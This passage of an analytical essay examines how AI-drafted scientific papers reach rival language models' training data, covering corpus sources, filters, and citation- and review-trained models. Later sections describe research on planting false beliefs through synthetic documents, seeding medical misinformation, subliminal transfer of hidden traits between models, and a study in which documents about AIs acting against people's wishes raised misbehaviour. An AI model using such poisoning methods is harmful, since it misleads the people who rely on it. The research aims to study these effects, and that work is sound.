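Other open projects use similar sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of only public-domain and openly licensed text. It includes the openly licensed papers from peS2o, PubMed Central and arXiv, and the abstract of every arXiv paper, because arXiv lets anyone reuse abstracts. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, lists arXiv, PubMed, S2ORC and the philosophy archive PhilPapers.

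These lists overlap, even where the dataset names differ. S2ORC is a collection of full-text papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and peS2o is a cleaned version of it, so OLMo 2, the Common Pile and K2-V2 all draw on the same collection. S2ORC also still receives new papers. *SciTBERT* (2026), which describes a family of language models for scientific and technical text, used a copy from March 2026. A paper in Semantic Scholar's database can therefore reach several developers without any of them choosing it.

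| Corpus | Main scientific sources | Most recent papers | Weight given to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | peS2o, arXiv | Not listed | 1.5% of tokens from peS2o |
| Olmo 3 | Academic PDFs, arXiv | December 2024 for PDFs, April 2023 for arXiv | 14.5% of tokens |
| Common Pile | peS2o, PubMed Central, arXiv | Late 2024 | Favoured sources repeated up to six times |
| K2-V2 | arXiv, PubMed, S2ORC, PhilPapers | Not listed | Not listed |

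### Turning a PDF into training text

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, which is not always enough to recover the reading order, so columns, captions and page numbers can end up mixed together. *olmOCR* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's solution, a model that takes an image of the page, along with the raw characters and their positions, and writes out the text in reading order. To produce training examples for this model, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribe pages, with instructions to convert equations and tables into standard notation, drop headers and footers, keep references and footnotes, and invent nothing.

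A language model transcribes nearly every PDF before Olmo 3 is trained on it. Filtering causes larger losses, mostly in two steps. Text extraction, with its checks for language and spam, removed 78 million PDFs, and a final set of rules about tables, numbers and language removed another 40 million.

Papers on arXiv are easier to process because most authors upload the source files for the PDF. The K2-V2 team converted these files directly and removed figures and reference lists. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, also removed the acknowledgements and appendices. Removing these sections makes sense if the aim is to teach a model from the body of a paper, but it discards some of the best clues to how the paper was written. Fabricated references appear in the reference list, and authors who disclose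 their use of AI often do so in the acknowledgements.

### Extra weight for science

Developers rarely train on sources in the proportions they find them. To choose the proportions for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and tested them on questions about science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then fitted equations that predict a model's performance from its mix, and looked for the mix with the best predicted performance.

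Academic PDFs made up 10.4% of the collected text and 13.6% of the training text. The team raised this share by leaving out nearly half of the web text. They did not repeat the PDFs overall, but they did repeat the arXiv papers about 2.4 times on average. Science and software also made up a much larger share of the web pages in the chosen mix than they do of the web itself.

Kandpal and colleagues set their weights partly by judgement. They trained a separate model on each large source, gave more weight to the sources whose models did well, and assumed that the small sources were good. They repeated the favoured sources up to six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. In tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge, a small model trained on this mix did better than models trained on six other datasets, possibly because so much of the text was relevant. Any developer who wants a model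 to be good at science has the same incentive to favour papers, and a machine-drafted paper gets the same extra weight as the others.

### What closed developers disclose

Companies that keep their training data private used to reveal more about it, as Vu and colleagues show by tracing successive models. For the first Llama, Meta listed arXiv, Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the second, it wrote only "A new mix of publicly available online data." OpenAI named its main sources for models up to GPT-3 but none for GPT-4. When companies still published lists, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 trained models on parts of Common Crawl.

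The EU's AI Act has since forced some disclosure by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover public and private datasets, text scraped from the web, user data, and synthetic (model-generated) data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from the leading developers (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule, and many companies published summaries around then.

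OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the most useful of these for the second premise. It lists academic and research repositories among the most relevant sites OpenAI crawled, and dates the crawl from about March 2013 to May 2026. By then, a substantial minority of new papers in some fields were drafted by AI, so the crawler almost certainly collected some of them. OpenAI filtered the text "for quality and safety" but gives no details showing whether those papers remained.

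The delay between a paper's posting and the release of a model trained on it can also be short. GPT-6 Astra went on the European market on 3 September 2026, so its training data could have included a paper posted within the previous four months, in May. For Olmo 3, the delay was about a year.

The summaries are too vague to show whether rivals trained on the same papers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's and Google's summaries have similar grades, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+. The lab has found 80 summaries and believes that 46 other models should have one but don't. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) noted that no developer had listed the specific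 websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't say which version. Later that month, the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Papers behind paywalls

Crawlers can't collect most subscription journals without bypassing paywalls. OpenAI says its crawler doesn't do this, and Anthropic says its crawler doesn't bypass password protection. To train on those journals lawfully, a developer generally needs to buy access.

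Some publishers have sold AI developers access to their content. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft, and Wiley reported income from such licensing. The developers disclose little about these deals. Anthropic says that it buys some datasets and obtains others through agreements. In response to the EU form's question about whether it has signed commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives.

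These deals could make rival models either more or less alike. A publisher that sells the same journals to four companies enlarges the pool of text they share, while an exclusive deal gives one company papers that the others lack. Outsiders can't tell which kind of deal is more common without seeing the terms. But every developer can get the open literature at almost no cost, and it includes the large biomedical journals and the arXiv papers in which researchers have measured the most machine-written text.

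### Whether filters would keep a machine-drafted paper out

Suppose a model drafted a paper from real results, the authors changed little, and a journal accepted it. It is well written and its findings are sound. Developers have several filters that might remove it, though they designed most of them for other problems.

A cut-off date is the most reliable way to exclude AI-written papers. A corpus that ends before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 will contain almost none. Olmo 3's arXiv set ends in April 2023 and so is nearly free of them, but only by accident, because the team chose that older set for its preserved mathematical notation. Olmo 3's PDFs run to the end of 2024. An early cut-off excludes everything published since, which a company selling a research assistant is unlikely to accept.

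Deduplication removes copies. Ettinger and colleagues removed 2.3% of the PDFs with a method that looks for pairs of documents at least 75% alike. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Two papers that a model drafted on the same pattern may make the same argument in the same order, but both would stay in the training data because they will have few 20-word sequences in common.

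Quality filters mostly screen out damaged or unwanted text. The Common Pile's filters remove foreign-language pages, toxic content, and badly scanned documents, which are detected by their improbable words. A fluent paper passes all of these filters.

Some quality filters might even favour machine-written text. Olmo 3's web pages were scored by a classifier whose examples of good text came from four collections. One consists of explanations written by Reddit users, but the other three (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot answers. The examples of poor text were ordinary web pages. In an example Ettinger and colleagues give, the model trains on the top 5% of pages seven times and never on the bottom 40%, so even a slight bias towards a chatbot's style could have a large effect. They didn't use this classifier on the main set of PDFs. Xu and colleagues, however,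 had language models score the quality of arXiv papers and kept those with high scores. Researchers could easily check for bias by having such a model score human and machine versions of the same passage.

An AI-text detector such as Pangram could probably remove many AI-drafted papers, though it would miss some that authors had reworked or that came from a very new model. Neither Ettinger and colleagues nor Kandpal and colleagues list a detector among their filters. Kandpal and colleagues did avoid datasets known to come from language models, because it is legally unclear who may license such text, but that rule doesn't exclude a journal article whose author used ChatGPT.

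Reliable watermarks would make detection easier. Since August 2026, EU rules have required AI-generated content to carry marks that software can read, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Vu and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on watermarks to clean their data. The marks are hard to detect reliably and often easy to remove, and a developer can look for a rival's watermark only if the rival shares a way to detect it. Converting a paper to plain text would also delete any mark stored in the file rather than in the choice of words.

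A retraction list would catch only papers that a journal has withdrawn, and journals have acted on very few papers with even an obvious defect such as fabricated references. The paper in this example has no such defect. Even if a model chose the obstacle named in its introduction, a journal has no grounds to retract the paper if that obstacle is reasonable.

### An illustrative estimate of the share

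Nobody has measured how much of a leading model's training text consists of machine-drafted papers. A rough figure is still useful, and the following one uses round numbers chosen for illustration. Suppose that science makes up 10% of a corpus, that a quarter of this science is recent enough for a model to have drafted it, and that models drafted 15% of the recent part. The share of the whole corpus is then

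0.10 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.00375, or about 0.4%.

The 10% is a little below Olmo 3's figure. The 15% is close to the estimate for ordinary computer-science papers from 2025 and would be too high for the leading biomedical journals. The quarter is mostly a guess, and depends on how much old literature the developer includes and when the collection ends. The result would be 0.05% if a tenth of the science were recent and models had drafted 5% of that, and 1.25% if half were recent and models had drafted 25% of that.

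In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.4% is about 22 billion tokens, roughly as many as in the entire arXiv collection before the team repeated it. Developers deliberately add more machine-written text than that. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens, more than half of which Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. The synthetic text consists mainly of exercises in mathematics, programming, question answering and reasoning.

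The overall share can be misleading because a research AI usually works on one topic at a time. Suppose chemists first described a class of materials in 2025. All the papers on it are recent, so if models drafted 15% of recent papers, they drafted 15% of the research papers a later model can learn from on that topic. For an older subject such as solid electrolytes, if half of the papers were recent, the share would be 7.5%. News articles, patents and web pages about the topic would change these figures, and some of those are also machine-written.

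Framing is also least settled for new topics. Human-written papers have described the difficulties of batteries in many ways over decades, but a model has fewer accounts to learn from when a material dates from 2025. The early review articles, which try to identify the main problems, are more often machine-generated than other papers, at least in computer science.

### Adding a plan to every paper

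A finished paper rarely explains its framing, such as why the authors started with one problem and not another. Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried to supply this missing reasoning. They had versions of Alibaba's Qwen model reconstruct how someone might have planned each of 1.8 million arXiv papers dated from 2006 to January 2026.

Qwen summarised every section. It used the summaries to write a request that the paper could be a response to, and then a plan covering the goals, the evidence and the order of the argument. It added a passage before each section about what that section should establish, and left the published sections unchanged. The papers totalled about 30 billion tokens and the expanded versions 57 to 60 billion, so Qwen wrote about half of the resulting text.

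Models trained on the expanded papers wrote better academic prose than models trained on the same papers without the plans. However, Qwen inferred each plan from the finished paper, and the actual research may have begun with a failed experiment or a new instrument. A student model trained on these plans therefore learns Qwen's account of how research comes about, even when people wrote every word of the original papers.

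### Learning from citations

Citations can teach priorities more directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas that will have a large impact, and measures impact by citations. The method has three stages.

The first step was to build 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had clearly more citations than the other. Matching by field and year matters because biologists cite more than mathematicians do, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

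Next they trained a model called Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them, and picks the one it expects to have more citations. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct pick earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward *r* with the others in the group:

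advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the reasoning behind the two correct answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other six less likely.

In the last stage, the Judge trains another model, Scientific Thinker. The Thinker reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. The Judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. With five ideas, one that wins three of its four comparisons gets 0.75. Over many rounds, the Thinker becomes more likely to propose ideas that the Judge predicts will be cited.

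The most accurate Judge picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before this training. Its accuracy was 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training examples. Tong and colleagues also report that the Thinker's ideas won more comparisons than those of the models it started from. These comparisons predict impact, but nobody can yet count the citations of papers based on the ideas.

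A model that learns to predict the text of papers picks up priorities as a side effect, whereas here the algorithm rewards it for having them. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the Judge ranks a paper on an optimisation method above one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation will remain relevant for longer. That may be good advice, but citations also go to fashionable topics, well-known groups and methods that many people already use, and a neglected problem can be important because few people are working on it. If papers on the conductivity of solid electrolytes attract more citations than papers on their manufacturing, this training gives a Thinker little incentive to suggest work on manufacturing. Matching papers by field does at least keep the Judge from learning to favour fields that attract more citations overall.

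If several developers trained on citation counts, their systems would come to share priorities even if no model had ever drafted a paper. Tong and colleagues trained eight models from two developers, Alibaba and Meta, and all eight became better at predicting the same citations. The citations in the dataset go back many years, and people chose most of them. Machine authorship would matter more in later versions of the dataset, as models help choose more of the references. Authors who adopt AI already cite somewhat different work.

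A model may not need special training to learn what a field rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which Tong and colleagues did not train, scored 81.6% on the same test, almost as high as their best Judge. It may have learned each field's preferences from ordinary text, or it may have learned which of the test papers had become famous, since they were old enough to be in its training data.

### Learning from reviews

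Models that write peer reviews learn from similar judgements. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained one on about 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, together with their reviews and scores. The model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to check, open questions and findings. Each strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log.

Training began with imitation. A much larger Qwen model worked through papers in this way, and the reviewer model learned from its steps. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for valid steps, for a complete review, for technical depth and grounding in the paper, and for a score close to the human one. The last of these is

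reward = 1 − |model's score − average human score| / 9,

where 9 is the width of the scale from 1 to 10. If the human reviewers gave a paper 6 on average and the model gives it 8, it earns 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. A model that sees promise in a paper the reviewers disliked therefore loses reward even if it is right.

Human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of other systems on three of four measures of quality. Fang and colleagues also tested it on papers in which researchers had inserted logical errors. It found 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. Reviews that people rate highly can evidently still miss most of the mistakes. A research AI that used such a reviewer to choose among its own projects might therefore learn more about what reviewers like than about what is correct.

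AI can influence these lessons at several points. Human reviewers had begun using language models well before they assessed the 2025 papers, so some of the "human" scores probably reflect a model's output. The reviewer model imitated steps from Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B evaluated the depth and grounding of its reviews. Only the first influence comes through published reviews. The other two are forms of direct training on another developer's model, and would remain even if no reviewer at the conference used AI.

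The reviews also come from a narrow source. Most journals keep their reviews private, while ICLR publishes them, and Fang and colleagues note that earlier reviewer models also used ICLR data. Systems from different groups are thus learning from a single machine learning conference how to judge research. The habits of that community, such as asking for more comparisons on standard tests, could carry over to fields where they make less sense.

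ProReviewer and Scientific Judge are research prototypes, built mainly at universities. Some conferences already use AI reviews, as AAAI has done, but a general chatbot can write a review without being trained on old ones, so their use is little evidence of how the models were trained. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention citation counts or peer reviews. It does mention examples of professional work it commissioned from experienced people, and synthetic data from its own and others' models. Those categories are broad enough to include training in choosing research projects, so it's unclear from the summary whether commercial models already receive it.

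## What a model takes over from machine-written papers

The third premise is that models adopt the framing and priorities of the papers they are trained on. A model trained on thousands of AI-drafted papers might instead pick up their vocabulary and little else. Most of the direct evidence is about false statements, because a researcher can invent one, add it to training text and then ask the model about it.

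### Four kinds of inheritance

In the table, a hypothetical developer has trained a model on AI-drafted papers about solid electrolytes, the battery materials in the earlier example.

| What the model takes over | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Pivotal" where most people would write "important" | The model uses the word more often, but its claims stay the same |
| A false statement | A compound that doesn't exist | The model describes the compound as real |
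| A framing | Low conductivity as the main obstacle | Asked what holds the field back, the model names conductivity first more often |
| A priority | Conductivity projects ahead of manufacturing projects | Told about both problems and given a fixed budget, the model spends more of it on conductivity |

"More often" means more often than a comparison model, with web search switched off for both. A good comparison model would be identical except that it trained on human-written accounts of the same studies. A model trained on neither version would be a weaker comparison, because the papers report real studies, and a model could reasonably bring up conductivity more after training on many conductivity measurements. If the model trained on the AI-written papers names conductivity in 70 of 100 answers and the comparison model in 55, and the gap persists over several training runs, the AI drafting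 caused it.

A single answer can reveal a false statement but not a framing, because conductivity is a good answer that the twin often gives too. A model's framing can also differ from its priorities. It might describe both obstacles evenly and still put all the money into conductivity, perhaps because papers on conductivity report clearer successes.

### Errors that passed into models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s, where digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. It reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

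The team gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3 had no search tool, so it must have learned the phrase in training. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Claude 3.5, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that the most likely source was the web archive Common Crawl.

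This is good evidence that a mistake in a few documents can reach rival models. The phrase came from a bad scan and a mistranslation, so this is not a case of one model learning from another. The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, possibly because of AI-assisted writing, but Snoswell and colleagues did not show that a model wrote any of the 22 papers.

The case of bixonimania is harder to interpret. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented this eye condition and described it in blog posts and preprints by a fictitious author at a fictitious university. In the preprints, she wrote that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that when a user described red eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis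 and allergies. If the user ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, the chatbots eventually suggested bixonimania. A peer-reviewed paper also cited it as an emerging condition.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from Common Crawl ends up in models through training, although she doubted that so few mentions would get through. She also points out that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time, and says she noticed "immediately" that they had picked up the blogs and preprints. That speed fits search better than training, because a new model usually appears months after its training text. One could settle the question by asking two models the same questions with search off, one with a corpus that ends before the first blog post and the other with a corpus that ends well after it.

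Fabricated references would make a better test of whether errors pass from model to model, since a model probably invented most of them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many of the false references carry the identifier of a real, unrelated paper. If a later model, with search off, gave the same false title with the same wrong identifier, it would almost certainly have learned it from the published error. A matching title alone would prove little, because two models can easily invent the same plausible title.

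### Planting a false belief

Experimenters can control the dose by writing the documents themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They chose 24 false claims and treated each one separately:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model turned the description into about 40,000 varied documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, averaging 500 tokens each.
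3. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of text.
4. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks and whether it held to the claim under challenge.

One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Besides being asked for the temperature, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Llama used most of the planted claims in tasks like these. It usually kept to them when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, making the model reason for longer did little to stop it from relying on planted claims.

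Plausible claims, such as those about recent events or the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane, held up much better than the implausible claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as wrong when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

Models typically began to adopt the planted claims after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That would be less than a millionth of Olmo 3's training corpus. Training is a less likely explanation for bixonimania, which had only a few documents supporting it, although fewer documents may be enough for an invented name because there is no true account to displace.

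Some fields could supply this many documents. Researchers counted 23,005 papers based on nine public health datasets in 2025 alone, and many of the papers followed the same pattern. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, the apparent standing of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference, so a weak journal might influence a model as much as a good one. Paraphrases of one text were enough to change a model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied a claim to related tasks much more readily when the documents varied. AI-drafted papers from thousands of laboratories have that variety, because they describe different experiments even when their introductions are similar.

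Real papers will probably have a weaker effect, for two reasons. The planted documents made up half of the fine-tuning text and were written only to reinforce one claim, while a paper may describe its obstacle in only two of several hundred sentences. Real corpora also contain disagreement. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that 31% of the relevant documents in Dolma, a large open corpus, support the false claim that vaccines cause autism, which leaves a majority that don't. Corpora may contain less disagreement with a paper's framing than with a false claim, though, because few papers set out to rebut another paper's introduction.

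An experiment with medical misinformation suggests that even a small share of the training data can have some effect on a model. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues made misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The earlier illustrative estimate for AI-drafted papers, 0.4% of a corpus, is 400 times as large. But those papers contain thousands of different claims, most of them true, and only the content that leans in one direction would have a cumulative effect.

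### Learning from what papers leave out

Models also learn from absences. If researchers publish their successes and file away their failures, a model trained on the result has little reason to expect failure. Chauhan calls the size of this distortion the null result gap. For the hypotheses *h* that appear in a field's published literature,

Δ = P(the literature presents *h* as successful) − P(*h* is true or survives replication).

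With the psychology figures given earlier, Δ = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 was measured in an attempt to repeat 100 studies, but the 0.92, the share presented as successful, is assumed. The two numbers also describe different sets of studies, since the 100 were a sample, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Chauhan treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems fair.

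Chauhan then estimates how much a research AI might enlarge the gap. Searching for papers, writing a summary and judging the result each get a multiplier, and the product is 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18. None of these multipliers was measured on a research AI. The 1.4, for example, is a judgement informed by a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Chauhan shows that lower multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 still give 1.52. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation rules out a system that corrects the bias and shows only what would follow if each stage favoured positive results.

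The multipliers also measure only how a system uses papers while it works, not how much of the gap a model takes over in training. One could measure the effect of training by asking a model, with search off, for the probability that each of a set of studies will replicate, using replications newer than its training data. If 36% of the studies replicated and the model's average forecast was 92%, it would have taken over the whole gap. An average forecast near 36% would mean that it had learned to discount the literature.

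People created most of this gap before language models existed. AI-drafted papers could widen it, especially the formulaic ones, because a paper mill that searches hundreds of variables for significant associations has no reason to write up the pairs that don't show one.

Omissions can pass from one model to the next when a large share of the training text is machine-written. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on real clinical text and had them write new text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the machine-written text and repeated the cycle. A set of real clinical notes contained 656 different medical terms, while the first synthetic set had 464 and the fourth had 222. A sample of radiology reports from the fourth round no longer mentioned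 any masses, nodules or fractures.

Framing a diagnosis partly means listing the possibilities worth considering, and here the list got shorter even though no document stated anything false. But after the first round, the models trained only on machine-written text, and each learned from a copy of itself. A developer who adds some AI-drafted papers to a large human literature is doing something much milder.

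### Subliminal learning

Everything described so far that a model takes over from papers is either visible in the text or noticeably missing from it. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also acquire a trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait, and they named this subliminal learning. If AI-drafted papers carried such signals between rival models, checking the papers' content would not be enough to catch them.

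*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it only to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those lists. The student now often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

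Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, and so had started from the same weights, but not when they had started from different ones. Their explanation is roughly that a love of owls slightly changes how the teacher's units act on one another, and since the same units also produce numbers, the numbers change a little too. Training pushes the student's weights towards whatever would produce those numbers. If the student started as a copy of the teacher, this adjustment also tends to produce the love of owls, but a model with different weights needs a different adjustment to produce the same numbers, and that adjustment needn't have anything to do with owls.

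Most later studies also found that the effect is weak or absent between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether number lists could transfer preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. When Qwen learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, it named the tiger 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

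*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill, rather than a preference, could pass from a teacher model to its students. The teacher, a Qwen model, had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and the students trained on its answers to unrelated everyday instructions. In the most successful setup, a student from the same base model reached 59.8%, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

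A student model can pick up a teacher's preference even when the two don't share a base model, though the effect is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small open models and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

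A very large number of trials can reveal a small transfer between unrelated models. Part of the signal in Pythia seems to be how often each number appears, which a student can learn whatever its weights. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest transfers between Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's ordinary language got worse.

Transfer was more consistent when the student had access to the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, with preferences passing in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This matters for distillation, but a published paper contains only the text the model produced, so developers who collect papers do not get those probabilities.

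Whether pretraining could pass on hidden signals is also uncertain, because most of these experiments fine-tune a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) and leave the model's own weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to this method, but newer results contradict that. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time. When all of a student's weights were trained, it did so only 3% of the time, but such students also acquired the preference when given far more data. Pretraining adjusts all the weights and uses enormous amounts of data, so the experiments don't rule out that it could pass on hidden signals.

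A teacher model's preferences pass to student models from other families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, teachers with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that mentioned it or seemed to favour it. Students from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later analysis found that these answers contained faint traces of the preference that the filter had missed but that people and language models could often identify by reading.

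For rival developers, the danger therefore lies mostly in the papers' content, including slants too slight to notice in any one paper. The main exception is companies that build on the same open model, such as Llama or Qwen. Their systems share a base, so a research AI from one company could pass hidden traits to another company's model through text. Even then, the experiments used one teacher model with one fixed bias, so their results may not carry over to real papers, which usually have several human authors.

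### When a single example is enough

An experiment on metaphors gives reason to doubt that a few documents can change a model's preferences. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) started from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1 8B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 950 ordinary instructions and answers, and on 30 metaphors that taught it the format but avoided the five topics under study. They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five, including time and nostalgia, the model favoured one image, although the fine-tuning examples had not suggested it.

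Fortier and colleagues next added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food images were alien to the model, and it did not pick them up at all from one example. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 metaphors. The researchers had to repeat the example five to seven times before the sandwich appeared in the answers, and they tested this only for time.

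Training ran through the data up to 15 times, so "a single example" is a little misleading. The model may have seen the sandwich 15 times without adopting it, and five to seven copies amount to as many as 105 exposures.

Framings are like metaphors in that a writer can choose among many acceptable ones. If the result for metaphors carries over to framings, AI-drafted papers could use very little text to strengthen a common view of solid electrolytes in a later model, but could not easily give it a strange one. This limit is not very reassuring, because a model drafting an introduction will normally use the common framing anyway, and the premise requires only that the later model name conductivity more often than it otherwise would have.

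But fine-tuning is a poor guide to pretraining here. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the model's favourite images come from pretraining, and papers mostly enter the training data at that stage. Thousands of documents might instil a preference while the model's preferences are still forming, even if a handful of examples cannot do so in a finished model. Llama took on plausible falsehoods from thousands of varied documents, even after pretraining on text that contradicted them.

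The added example in the metaphor experiment also made up a much larger share of the training material on its topic. It was the only example about time in the fine-tuning data, whereas AI-drafted papers would make up perhaps 7.5% to 15% of the research papers on a subject, by the earlier illustrative figures. A preliminary check also found that how often an image appeared in the pretraining corpus did not by itself predict which image the model would favour. Counting the papers that blame conductivity may therefore be a poor way to predict what a model will say about batteries.

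### Facts, framing and priorities

The premise is well supported for facts. Models learn false statements from documents, rival models have learned the same false statement, and experiments show roughly how much text is needed to teach one. The errors traced so far came from people or scanners, but a model has no obvious way to tell a plausible machine error from a plausible human one, so there is little reason to expect it to learn them differently.

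The evidence on framing is indirect. Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's preferred image, and heavy training on machine text can remove rare diagnoses from its output, but none of these experiments used research papers to change how a model frames a scientific problem. It is reasonable to expect AI-drafted introductions to have a similar effect on which obstacles a model names, though the effect could be anything from negligible to substantial.

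The case that models absorb priorities is weaker still. Slocum and colleagues implanted only facts, and they say their work leaves open whether beliefs about what is good or worth doing can be implanted too. Models do learn priorities when a developer deliberately trains them with rewards for predicting citations, but the premise is about what they absorb from the text alone.

The closest experiment is about how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora with different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about AIs acting against people's wishes made the models do so more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the misalignment score, a measure of acting against people's wishes, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

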